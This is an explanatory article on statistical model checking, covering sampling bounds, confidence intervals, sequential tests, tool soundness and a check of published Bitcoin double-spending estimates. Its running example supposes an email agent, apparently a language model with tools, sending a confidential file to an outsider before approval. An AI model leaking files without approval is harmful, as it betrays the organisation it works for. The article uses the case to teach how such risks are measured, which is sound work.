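# Statistical model checking of AI systems under attack, and what its use on blockchains shows

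## What does statistical model checking check, and on what kind of system?

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to behave in a stated way. An analyst writes the behaviour as a precise property, runs the system (or a simulation of it) many times at random, counts the runs in which the property holds, and bounds how far the resulting frequency may lie from the true probability. Computer scientists developed the method to analyse systems too large for exact calculation. Researchers have since used it to study attacks, for instance to estimate how often a fraudster can reverse a payment on a blockchain, and to study systems that contain neural networks or language models.

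### Exhaustive search and where it stops

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France independently proposed the original, non-statistical form of model checking in the early 1980s, as an automatic substitute for proving programs correct by hand. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes a checker that needs a description of a system with finitely many states and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A typical specification is "Two processes never use the shared printer at the same moment." The checker then searches all the states the system can reach. If some path breaks the specification, most checkers print that path as a counterexample, which engineers value for debugging. Otherwise, the specification holds with no margin of error.

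The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system, a problem called state explosion. According to Clarke and colleagues, a counter with n bits has 2ⁿ states, and n processes with m states each can have mⁿ joint states. Ten processes with ten states each can therefore have ten billion joint states. Compact ways of representing large sets of states have made it possible to check some much larger systems, but on standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm avoids the problem in the worst case.

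Systems that involve chance have the same difficulty. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can compute the exact probability of a behaviour, but it must build a representation of the whole state space. *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2004) compared this with sampling on a textbook problem. Some number of philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. The problem is to check whether, whenever a philosopher is hungry, somebody eventually eats. The paper's sampling tool, APMC, estimated the probability of this from random runs, aiming to be within 0.01 of the true value.

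| Philosophers | States | PRISM, seconds | APMC, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64,858 | 0.87 | 56 |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10⁹ | 12 | 125 |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 137 | 387 |
| 25 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2,470 | 531 |
| 30 | not built | out of memory | 823 |
| 100 | not built | out of memory | 8,364 |

With up to 20 philosophers, the exact method is faster and more accurate, so there is no reason to sample. Beyond 25, the exact method stops working on the test machine, a workstation with 512 MB of memory, but sampling still works because APMC never stores more than one run at a time. Sampling is less precise, however. The property is supposed to hold with probability exactly 1, and an estimate accurate only to within 0.01 is not enough to distinguish 1 from 0.995.

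### States, events and runs

Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University set out the statistical method in 2002, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. They wanted to check discrete-event systems whose dynamics were too complex for the exact techniques of the day. Their definition has five parts.

At any time, the system is in a state s from a set S, which may be infinite. A labelling function L assigns to each state the basic facts that hold there, from a fixed finite list. The system stays in its state until an event occurs, then moves instantly to another state or back into the same one. A run is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … together with the times t₀, t₁, t₂, … that the system spends in each. If no further event can happen in some state, the system stays there forever. The system also has a probability law over runs,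 called a measure, which is needed to define the probability that a run has a given property.

*Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* (Younes, 2005) uses the standard example, a queue. The state is the number of items waiting. Three arrivals followed by a departure take an empty queue to 1, 2, 3 and back to 2, so a plot of the state against time looks like a staircase. The probability law specifies how likely each such staircase is.

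Two systems that can be attacked also fit this definition. The first is a blockchain, a shared ledger to which many computers add records in batches called blocks, each linked to the one before. When two versions of the chain compete, participants follow the longer one. An attacker can exploit this by paying a merchant on the public chain while secretly building a rival chain that leaves the payment out. If the rival chain grows longer, the payment disappears and the attacker has the money back, which is called double-spending. The state can be the number of blocks by which the public chain leads. An event occurs when either side finds a block, and the fact *overtaken* holds in every state where the lead is negative.

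The second system is an email agent, a language model that can search a mailbox, open attachments and send messages. Each such action is a tool call. The state must include everything that can influence what happens next, including the text the model has read and written so far, the contents of the mailbox and the files it can access. Each completed tool call is an event. Measuring time in tool calls is also convenient, because every state then lasts exactly one unit. The fact *leaked* holds once a confidential file has gone to someone outside the organisation.

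### Writing a property and judging one run

The properties that Younes and Simmons check come from continuous stochastic logic, a temporal logic with probabilities and deadlines. Its workhorse is the time-bounded "until", written φ₁ U≤t φ₂. A run satisfies it if φ₂ becomes true at some moment no later than t and φ₁ is true at every moment before that. When φ₁ is a statement that is always true, what remains is "φ₂ happens within t". The two example properties have this simple form:

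- "The attacker's chain overtakes the honest chain within t" becomes: true U≤t *overtaken*.
- "The email agent sends out a confidential file within 50 tool calls" becomes: true U≤50 *leaked*.

*Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) gives a mechanical, recursive rule for judging a run. If the remaining time allowance is negative on entering a state, the verdict is false. Otherwise, the verdict is true if φ₂ holds in that state and false if neither φ₁ nor φ₂ holds. If only φ₁ holds, the rule subtracts the time spent in the state from the allowance and repeats the check in the next state.

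Suppose the limit is 60 minutes and the attacker starts one block behind. The honest side finds a block at minute 9, so its lead grows to 2 with 51 minutes remaining. The attacker finds blocks at minutes 21, 34 and 52, which bring the lead to 1, 0 and −1. At minute 52, *overtaken* holds with 8 minutes left, so the verdict is true and the simulation can stop. With a limit of 45 minutes, the verdict for the same run is false because the attacker pulls ahead after the limit.

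The left-hand side of the "until" is needed when the order of events matters. Suppose a person can approve the sending of a file. The property "not *approved* U≤50 *leaked*" is true only of runs in which the file leaves before anyone has approved it. If approval comes at call 12 and the file goes out at call 20, the plain leak property is true of the run, but this stricter one is false, which is known by call 12. If an agent finishes its task at call 17 without a leak, no further events can occur, so both properties are false and checking can stop there.

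The logic also allows a probability inside a property, as in "within 50 calls the agent reaches a state from which a leak in the next five calls is at least 10% likely". A run alone doesn't show whether it satisfies such a property, so the tester has to start fresh samples from the states along it. Younes and Simmons note that the expected total is the number of outer samples times the number of inner ones, so a thousand of each makes a million. Checking nested properties also requires the system to be a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state, as Legay and Delahaye (2010) point out in *Statistical Model Checking*. This restriction doesn't apply to the two example properties, because neither is nested.

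### Two questions about the same probability

The verdicts on the runs are like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias p. One can ask two questions about p.

Younes and Simmons test whether p is above or below a threshold. For the email agent, the question might be whether the chance of a leak within 50 calls is below one in a thousand. The answer is yes or no, with bounds on the chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one. Distinguishing a probability of 0.00100 from one of 0.00101 would take impractically many runs, so the tester also sets a narrow band around the threshold and accepts either answer when p falls inside it.

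Hérault and colleagues estimate p itself. Their algorithm returns the observed frequency, which lies within a precision ε of p except with an error probability of at most δ. They can state the number of runs in advance, whereas the sequential test that Younes and Simmons prefer can stop after any run, and usually stops sooner when p is far from the threshold.

In the notation of the PRISM tool's manual page *Statistical Model Checking*, where F means "eventually", the threshold question about the agent is `P<0.001 [ F<=50 "leaked" ]` and the estimation question is `P=? [ F<=50 "leaked" ]`. An estimate can also answer the threshold question if the threshold falls outside the interval around the estimate. If it falls inside, PRISM's confidence-interval method returns no value. Which question to ask depends on the decision. A merchant choosing how many blocks to wait before shipping goods needs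 a probability for each waiting time, while a rule for releasing a product requires only a yes or a no.

Sen and colleagues asked the same question about systems already in use, for which an analyst has only recorded runs and cannot generate more, and built a tool called VeStA for them. VeStA, APMC and Younes's Ymer were among the first statistical model checkers. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) names UPPAAL SMC, PRISM, MODES, PLASMA LAB, COSMOS and MULTIVESTA among the current ones. It adds that developers in industry are now writing new ones, such as SMC STORM, and cites case studies in fields ranging from hardware and biology to cybersecurity.

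### What the method assumes

The 2002 procedure of Younes and Simmons is not tied to a particular kind of model. It requires sample runs and a probability law over them, but no other knowledge of the system's inner workings. Legay and Delahaye likewise include any system with a probability space for the property in question, even if the system's next move depends on its whole history. The method therefore looks attractive for learned components, whose inner workings nobody can write down as a table of transitions. It still has six requirements.

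1. The state changes only at events. Between events no relevant fact changes, so one look at the labels per state is enough. This is the mildest of the six. Younes and Simmons thought that their procedure could also handle systems with continuously changing quantities, given a suitable simulator.

2. The tester can read the labels without error. For *overtaken* this means comparing two chain lengths. For *leaked*, somebody or something has to decide whether a file was confidential and whether the recipient was an outsider. If those decisions are sometimes wrong, the runs yield an estimate of how often the labeller reports a leak, which is a different quantity.

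3. One fixed probability law governs all the runs. An estimate from last month's runs is an estimate under last month's law. If the attacker has since bought more computing power, or the agent's users have begun to send it different requests, the statistical guarantee does not carry over.

4. Every choice has a probability. Suppose a model allows the attacker either to publish a block or to hold it back, and assigns no probability to the two options. Then there is no single chance of overtaking, only one for each strategy. Legay and Delahaye attach "a big warning" to this case. PRISM will sample such a model anyway, after displaying a message, by picking uniformly among the options, and the resulting number belongs to an attacker who decides at random.

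5. The tester can produce independent runs on demand. Independence means that the outcome of one run carries no information about the outcome of another. Sen and colleagues do without the "on demand" part, but lose the ability to fix the error bounds beforehand.

6. Every run settles the property in finite time. A deadline normally takes care of this, which is why Younes and Simmons left out properties without one. For those, PRISM cuts runs off at 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if any run is still undecided. Throwing the undecided runs away would be simpler, and Younes shows what goes wrong. In his example a system makes a certain transition within 100 time units with probability 0.63, and the claim under test is that this probability is at least 0.9. If the recordings all stop before time 50, about 39 runs in 100 show the transition and the other 61 show nothing either way.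 An analyst who drops the 61 is left with 39 successes out of 39, and accepts the false claim with a p-value of 0.016, which most people would read as strong evidence.

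## How many runs are needed, and what does the answer guarantee?

Suppose the property describes something bad, such as a leak, and call a run in which it holds a failure. Each run is then like a coin toss, with an unknown probability p of failure. If s of k runs fail, the natural estimate of p is p̂ = s/k, and statistics gives a bound on how far p̂ is likely to be from p. The bound depends on k and s but not on the number of states, which is why sampling still worked with a hundred philosophers.

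### Fixing the number of runs in advance

In 1959 Okamoto proved that the chance of p̂ exceeding p by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). In the proof, X is 1 for a run that fails and 0 otherwise. If p̂ is too high by at least ε, the sum S of the k differences X − p is at least kε, so e^(λS) is at least e^(λkε) for any positive λ. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a positive level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Because the runs are independent, the mean of e^(λS) is a product of k equal factors, each at most e^(λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma. The chance of an overestimate of at least ε is therefore at most e^(kλ²/8 − λkε). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2kε²).

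The same argument covers underestimates. The chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is then at most 2e^(−2kε²), and requiring this to be no more than δ gives the Okamoto bound:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, the numerator is ln 20 ≈ 2.996 and the denominator 0.02, so 150 runs are enough.

| Precision ε | Error probability δ | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
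| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,844,440 |

Making the error margin ε ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs. Raising the confidence level 1 − δ requires far fewer extra runs, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. At ε = 0.05, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the number of runs from 738 to 1,981.

Greater confidence requires relatively few extra runs, which helps an analyst who wants several answers from the same runs, such as a merchant who needs an attack success probability for each waiting time. The UPPAAL documentation page *Verifying Requirements* states that the confidence level in the tool's plots applies to only one bar at a time. The chance that at least one of ten bounds fails is at most the sum of their ten error probabilities. Setting δ = 0.005 for each bound gives 95% confidence that all ten hold, and raises the number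 of runs from 738 to 1,199.

The guarantee describes the procedure before anyone sees the data. If many analysts each made 738 runs, at most 5% of them would get an estimate that was off by 0.05 or more. An individual analyst can't tell whether their own estimate is one of these. The margin of error ε is also absolute, so it can be large relative to a small failure rate. With ε = 0.01 and an estimated failure rate of 0.002, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.012, six times the estimate.

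### Few failures, or none

Okamoto's bound has to work for every p, including p = ½, where coin tosses scatter most. Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, makes use of the observed count. Its upper end is the value of p at which a count of s or fewer failures would have probability δ/2. Its lower end is the value at which a count of s or more would have probability δ/2. Budde and colleagues give the computing formula:

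[ B(δ/2; s, k−s+1), B(1−δ/2; s+1, k−s) ]

Here B(x; a, b) is the value that a Beta(a, b) random variable falls below with probability x, and statistics packages can compute it. When s = 0, the lower end is 0, and when s = k, the upper end is 1.

The interval lies entirely below the true p with probability at most δ/2, because that requires an improbably low count. The same bound applies to an interval entirely above p, which requires an improbably high count. The interval therefore contains p with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever p is.

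Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, use the example of a possibly loaded die that is thrown five times without landing on one. At δ = 0.1, Okamoto's bound puts the probability of a one between 0 and 0.55, while Clopper and Pearson's method narrows this to between 0 and 0.45. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Budde and colleagues calculate that Clopper and Pearson's method needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Okamoto's bound.

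A system with failure probability p completes n runs without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If no run fails, setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If the email agent completes 1,000 runs without a leak, the upper bound on its leak rate is about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. One leak in those 1,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

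The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval splits it equally between both sides, so its upper end after n clean runs is about 3.7/n. To claim that failures are rarer than one in a million, a tester therefore needs about 3 million clean runs by the one-sided rule or about 3.7 million by the two-sided interval, unless they use special methods for very small probabilities.

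### Wald's test

A tester who needs only a yes-or-no answer can often stop much sooner. Suppose a company wants to release the email agent if its leak rate is 1% or lower and hold it back if the rate is 2% or higher. Rates between 1% and 2% form the indifference region, where the company accepts either decision. The company allows a 5% chance (α) of holding back an agent whose rate is 1% and a 5% chance (β) of releasing one whose rate is 2%.

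The sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and Simmons took from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), compares the two rates after every run. After m runs with d failures, the tester computes

Λ = (0.02/0.01)^d × (0.98/0.99)^(m−d),

which is how many times likelier these verdicts are at a rate of 2% than at 1%. If Λ is at least (1 − β)/α = 19, the tester decides for 2%. If Λ is at most β/(1 − α) = 1/19, the decision is for 1%. Otherwise the tester makes another run.

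Taking logarithms turns this into a running score. Each leak adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693, each clean run subtracts about 0.01015, and the test ends when the score reaches +2.944 or −2.944. If the agent never leaks, the company can release it after 291 runs, and each leak postpones that by about 69 runs. If the agent leaks five times in the first 56 runs, the score reaches +2.944 and the agent fails the test.

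The average number of runs can be calculated from the score's average change per run. At a true rate of 1%, the score falls on average by 0.99 × 0.01015 − 0.01 × 0.693 ≈ 0.00312 per run. It ends near −2.944 about 95% of the time and near +2.944 about 5% of the time, so its average final value is about −2.65. By Wald's lemma, this value equals the average change per run times the average number of runs, so the test takes about 2.65 / 0.00312 ≈ 850 runs on average. At a true rate of 2%, the same calculation gives about 680.

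A test with the same error chances and a fixed number of runs needs about 1,550. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error chances at least as small needs fewer runs on average than the sequential test when the true rate is exactly one of the two being tested. Their proof doesn't cover rates in between. The sequential test is slowest when the true rate is near 1.4%, where it takes about 1,230 runs on average, and a single test can take many more.

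The 2002 paper by Younes and Simmons prints the test's two acceptance conditions the wrong way round, so anyone who implements the test from it should swap them. Otherwise, strong evidence for one hypothesis would lead the tester to accept the other. Wald's own rule is slightly approximate, because the score usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it. In this example, the true chance of either error could be as high as 5.3%.

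UPPAAL uses Wald's test to check whether a probability is above or below a threshold. This takes fewer runs than estimating the probability and then comparing it with the threshold (UPPAAL, *Syntax of Statistical Queries*).

### Intervals that miss too often

A procedure's 95% confidence intervals can miss the true value far more than 5% of the time. Budde and colleagues call a procedure sound if its intervals contain the true value p at least as often as the stated rate, whatever p is. Many common procedures reach that rate only on average over all values of p, which doesn't guarantee it for the particular system being tested.

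The textbook interval, also named after Wald, is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1−p̂)/k) at 95% confidence. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which p̂ roughly follows a bell curve when k is large. If a system fails in 1% of runs and is tested 50 times, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Then p̂ and the square root are both 0, so the interval is the single point 0, which excludes the true value. As a result, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 39% of the time. For the same 50 clean runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0 to 0.071, which includes the true value.

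Better approximations, such as the Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals, are also unsound. Wilson's interval with a continuity correction comes close, but still falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is near 0 or 1, as it usually is in safety claims.

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven tools. With some, the user sets the number of runs and the tool reports an interval. With others, the user sets the precision and the tool calculates the number of runs. Many offer both options.

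| Tool | User fixes the number of runs | User fixes the precision |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto: sound, wasteful | not offered |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson: sound | repeated Wald interval: unsound |
| FIG | Wilson: unsound | repeated Student's t: unsound |
| HYPEG | not offered | repeated Student's t: unsound |
| MODES (earlier versions) | Okamoto: sound, wasteful | Chen: soundness unproven |
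| MULTIVESTA | not offered | repeated Wald interval: unsound |
| PLASMA LAB | Okamoto: sound, wasteful | Okamoto: sound, wasteful |
| PRISM | Student's t: unsound | repeated Student's t: unsound |
| SBIP | normal: unsound | Okamoto: sound, wasteful |
| SMC STORM | not offered | Chen: soundness unproven |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson: sound | repeated Clopper-Pearson: unsound |

"Repeated" means the tool recomputes the interval as runs come in and stops once it is narrow enough. The Student's t interval is similar to the normal interval but adjusts for small samples. Five of the eight tools in the middle column are sound by default, but only two of the ten in the right-hand column are.

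UPPAAL SMC's intervals are sound when the user sets the number of runs, but lose their guarantee when the user asks for a precision. The reverse holds for SBIP, which gives a sound answer when the user asks for a precision but uses more runs than necessary. A reader of a published result therefore needs to know which setting produced it as well as which tool. "Wasteful" refers only to computing time, since an Okamoto interval has at least the confidence level it states. The table covers only defaults. PRISM, for example, offers the Okamoto bound as an option under the name APMC.

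Budde and colleagues checked whether unsoundness matters on real models. They estimated averages, such as the expected number of messages a protocol sends, rather than probabilities. For each of 44 benchmark cases, they computed a nominal 95% interval 5,000 times. With 1,000 runs per interval, the normal interval's coverage was below 95% by a statistically significant margin in 10 cases. The worst coverage was about 91%, which many users could accept. Recomputing the interval until it was narrow enough gave worse results, with significant shortfalls in 16 cases and a worst coverage of 72%.

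They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval for probabilities in both settings. A user who wants a given precision should first calculate how many runs the worst case, p̂ = ½, would need, then make exactly that many and compute the interval once. Their tool, MODES, has done this by default since version 3.1.281.

### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

UPPAAL's use of the Clopper-Pearson interval is sound in one column and unsound in the other because the interval's guarantee applies only when the number of runs doesn't depend on the results.

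Suppose a tester wants a 95% interval no wider than 0.1 and recomputes the Clopper-Pearson interval after every run. If no failures occur, the interval is first narrow enough after 36 runs, when it extends from 0 to 0.097. If exactly one of those 36 runs fails and no later run does, the interval is narrow enough after 54 runs, when it extends from 0.0005 to 0.099.

Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, which lies above both intervals. The chance of 36 clean runs is 0.9³⁶, about 2.3%, which is within the method's 2.5% limit on the chance that an interval falls entirely below the true rate. But the chance of exactly one failure in the first 36 runs and none in the next 18 is 36 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵³, which adds another 1.4% and brings the total to 3.6%. If the number of runs were fixed in advance, at 36, 54 or any other number, that chance could not exceed 2.5%.

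The excess arises because the results determine when the tester stops. An interval is narrowest when p̂ is near 0 or 1, so a chance streak that pushes p̂ towards either value also ends the test before later runs can correct it. Budde and colleagues calculated that, for nominal 90% intervals with ε = 0.05, repeated Clopper-Pearson intervals fall below 90% coverage for some values of p.

UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals* describes this stopping rule as a way to finish early. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the rule needs 411 runs when p is near ½ and may need only 72 when p is 0.05 or less. Calculations by Budde and colleagues show that intervals from this sequential rule can miss the true value more often than the chosen error level, which the UPPAAL page says should not happen.

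One sound way to save runs is to sample in two stages. The tester uses part of the allowed error probability on a small first sample, which gives a rough interval for p, and then plans the second sample for the worst value in that interval. Jegourel, Sun and Dong developed a scheme of this kind in *Sequential schemes for frequentist estimation of properties in statistical model checking* (2017), using a bound that tightens as p moves away from ½. The tester can also check after every run, using stricter intervals that keep the combined error within the allowed probability. According to Budde and colleagues, calculating how strict these intervals must be is already very hard for a few hundred runs.

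### Confidence sequences

A tester who wants to look at the results at any time, and stop for any reason, needs a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every run. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea back to Darling and Robbins in 1967. An ordinary 95% interval contains p with probability at least 95% if the number of runs is fixed in advance. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain p, including the one at which the tester stops.

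The simplest construction divides the error probability δ among successive intervals. The tester computes a sound interval after 100 runs and again each time the number of runs doubles. The first interval has error probability δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8, and so on, so the total never exceeds δ, however many intervals the tester computes. The scheme needs more runs than necessary because it ignores the fact that each interval uses all the data from the one before.

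Howard and colleagues also describe a family of constructions, the method of mixtures, which makes better use of the overlap. The method can be pictured as a set of gamblers, one for each candidate value q of the failure probability. Each gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every verdict, at odds that would be fair if q were the true value. If q is the true value, the chance that its gambler's fortune ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, by a 1939 theorem of Ville's. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so the tester discards every q whose gambler's fortune has reached 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

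If the gambler spreads the bets evenly over all possible failure rates, the fortune after n clean runs is 1/((n+1)(1−q)ⁿ). After 1,000 clean runs it exceeds 20 for every q above 0.99%. The ordinary two-sided bound from the same data is 0.37%, so being free to stop at any time makes the bound 2.7 times as loose here. When failures are rare, a gambler who concentrates the bets on small rates gets a tighter bound. In less extreme conditions, Howard and colleagues kept their interval at most twice as wide as the ordinary central-limit interval across five orders of magnitude of sample size.

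Some recent confidence sequences give up part of this protection. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes sequences that hold at every sample size from "asymptotic" ones, the counterparts of intervals based on the central limit theorem. Only the first kind is sound in the sense of Budde and colleagues. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues found the same misuse of fixed-sample intervals beyond coin tosses, in most earlier work on systems with free choices.

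### Error that more runs cannot remove

All these methods bound the distance between the estimate and the failure probability of the system that produced the runs. In most applications that system is a simulation. Write p_sim for its failure probability and p_real for that of the system people care about. Then

|p̂ − p_real| ≤ |p̂ − p_sim| + |p_sim − p_real|.

More runs shrink the first term on the right but not the second. Suppose a simulated email agent leaks in 1% of runs, while the real one, with real users and mailboxes, leaks in 3%. With 1.8 million simulated runs, the estimate will almost certainly lie between 0.9% and 1.1%. A sound 95% interval will be very narrow and exclude the real rate of 3%.

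*Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017), a study of models of electronic systems, argues that approximate answers are acceptable because analysts often know their models only approximately. That is a fair reason to forgo exact calculation, but it also means that ε understates the total error, by an amount that cannot be determined from simulated runs alone. Estimating |p_sim − p_real| requires comparing the simulation with observations of the real system.

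## How well did the method estimate double-spending attacks on Bitcoin?

Bitcoin is a fair test of statistical model checking because some double-spending attacks are simple enough to solve exactly. If a published interval differs from the exact value by more than chance can explain, there is an error in the model, the sampling or the comparison.

### Blocks, forks and confirmations

Bitcoin's users announce payments to a network of computers. Some of these computers, the miners, gather payments into blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous block, which is a short fingerprint computed from that block's contents. These hashes link the blocks into a chain. To add a block, a miner must find a number, called a nonce, that brings the new block's hash below a target value. Miners know no better method than trying nonces one by one, so a valid block is evidence of computing effort, or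 "proof of work". The successful miner earns new bitcoins. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power.

Sometimes two miners find a block at almost the same moment, and the chain forks into two branches. Rosenfeld (2012), in *Analysis of hashrate-based double-spending*, explains that computers settle such forks by following the longest chain. If the branches are tied, each computer keeps the one it received first, and the next block usually breaks the tie. Payments that appear only in the losing branch go back into the queue.

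A payment has one confirmation when it is in the latest block of the valid chain, two when another block follows, and so on. A cautious merchant waits for z confirmations, called the confirmation depth, before shipping. A double-spender therefore keeps the rival branch secret until the merchant has shipped and the branch is longer than the public one.

The usual advice is to wait for six confirmations. Rosenfeld traces this number to the assumptions that an attacker is unlikely to have more than 10% of the network's computing power and that a risk below 0.1% is negligible. He calls both assumptions arbitrary.

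### Why mining suits the method

Each hash a miner tries has the same tiny chance of success, whatever happened before, so a pool that has searched for an hour without finding a block is no closer to one than a pool that has just started. Waiting times with this property follow an exponential distribution. If blocks arrive every ten minutes on average, the chance of waiting longer than t minutes is e^(−t/10), so about 37% of waits last more than ten minutes.

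Analysts can also calculate the rate from public figures. A pool's average time per block is

difficulty × 2³² / hash rate,

where the hash rate is the number of hashes the pool tries per second and the difficulty is a number that the network adjusts every 2,016 blocks to keep the average near ten minutes. Chaudhary, Fehnker and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling and Verification of the Bitcoin Protocol*, worked this out for BitFury, a pool with 15% of the network's hash rate in August 2015, and got 3,622 seconds, or about an hour per block. *Profitable Double-Spending Attacks* (2019) cites experiments by Bowden and colleagues in which a model of this kind fitted block times from the live network.

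When an attacker with a share q of the total hash rate races against everyone else, the attacker finds the next block with probability q. The race is therefore a series of coin tosses with a known bias, whereas few other systems under attack have known probabilities. This assumes that hash rates and difficulty stay constant and that blocks reach everyone instantly. A different model is needed if the attacker slows the honest miners, for instance by flooding the network with transactions.

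### The exact chance of catching up

Let p = 1 − q be the honest miners' share, and suppose the attacker is z blocks behind. To draw level, the attacker has to gain one block on the public chain z times over. Write c for the chance of ever gaining one block. With probability q, the attacker finds the next block and has gained it. With probability p, the honest miners find it, and the attacker now has to gain two. So

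c = q + pc²,

which has the solutions 1 and q/p. When q is below one half, the smaller solution is the right one, and the chance of drawing level from z blocks behind is (q/p)^z. Overtaking takes one block more, so its chance is (q/p)^(z+1), as Rosenfeld also found. When q is one half or more, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually.

### The UPPAAL model

Chaudhary, Chand and Fehnker (2020) modelled the race in UPPAAL in *Double-Spending Analysis of Bitcoin*. Their model has four timed automata, which are diagrams of locations and the moves between them, with clocks attached. The automata represent an honest pool, a malicious pool, an ordinary user and a malicious user. The malicious user creates two transactions that spend the same coins, one for the public queue and one for the malicious pool only.

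Each pool waits in a location named Mining for an exponentially distributed time, at a rate that depends on its hash rate. The pool with the shorter wait finds the next block. The model stores the lengths of the two branches and leaves out the blocks themselves. When the attacker wins, the variable `raceSuccess` becomes true. The query was:

`Pr[#<=60000](<> MPool.raceSuccess)`

This query estimates the probability that `raceSuccess` becomes true within 60,000 steps. According to UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries*, a step is any discrete transition of the model, so creating a payment and finding a block both count as steps. The limit makes little difference for an attacker with less than half the hash rate, because within a few hundred blocks such an attacker usually either wins or falls too far behind to have a realistic chance of catching up.

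Chaudhary and colleagues ran the query for attackers with 5% to 50% of the hash rate, in steps of five points, and for depths of one to six. They tested these 60 combinations in two scenarios. In the first, the attacker starts mining the rival branch only after the merchant has shipped. In the second, the attacker mines in secret from the beginning. They report a 95% confidence interval about 0.1 wide for each combination in each scenario.

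The paper says it differs from Rosenfeld's work in using actual hash rates and difficulty, but these cancel out when calculating the probability that a double-spending attack succeeds. Doubling both pools' hash rates would make every race twice as fast without changing who wins. Rosenfeld points out that the probability depends on the number of blocks, not the time they take.

### An attacker who starts late

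An attacker who begins after z confirmations starts z blocks behind, so the probability of drawing level is exactly (q/p)^z. This value lies inside 59 of the 60 intervals.

| Attacker's share | Depth | Exact value | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.111 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.012 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.0000019 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.429 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.079 | 0.07 to 0.16 |
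| 40% | 6 | 0.088 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| 45% | 5 | 0.367 | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| 45% | 6 | 0.300 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

Only one interval, in the last row, misses the exact value, and it misses narrowly. The score of 59 out of 60 slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because almost any sensible model would have passed on 34 of the intervals. Of these, 28 run from 0 to 0.1, and six, for the attacker with half the hash rate, run from 0.9 to 1. Of the 26 intervals that could easily have failed, 25 contain the exact value, which is about the rate expected of 95% intervals.

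Chaudhary and colleagues write that the attack succeeds when the fork is longer than the main branch, which would make (q/p)^(z+1) the right formula, but that formula fits only four of the 26 informative intervals. The simulated attacker must have needed one block fewer than the description implies, either because a tie counted as a win or because the attacker started with one block already mined. The difference is large for a merchant. At depth one, an attacker with 30% of the hash rate would succeed 43% of the time rather than 18%.

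The third row shows where this kind of sampling stops being useful. An attacker with 10% of the hash rate who starts six blocks behind has a 1 in 531,441 chance of drawing level, but the reported interval extends to 1 in 10. For this attacker, the intervals at depths two to six are identical, although the true probability falls from 1.2% to 0.0002%, so a merchant cannot use them to judge how much safer it is to wait beyond the second confirmation.

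The intervals are so wide because UPPAAL stopped sampling once they were about 0.1 wide, which takes only 36 runs if the attack never succeeds. Estimating a probability of two in a million to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, would take about 200 million ordinary runs. The formula gives the probability in a one-line calculation.

### An attacker who starts early

A real attacker has no reason to wait for the merchant before mining. While the honest miners are finding z blocks, an attacker working in secret finds some number m. Rosenfeld gives the probability of each m as

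C(m+z−1, m) p^z q^m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. He also assumes that the attacker has mined one block before the attack begins. With that head start, the attacker needs to gain z − m more blocks, and has already won if m is at least z. Adding up the cases gives, for q below one half,

r = 1 − Σ C(m+z−1, m)(p^z q^m − p^m q^z), summed over m from 0 to z − 1.

At depth one this is just 2q, so an attacker with 30% of the hash rate succeeds 60% of the time.

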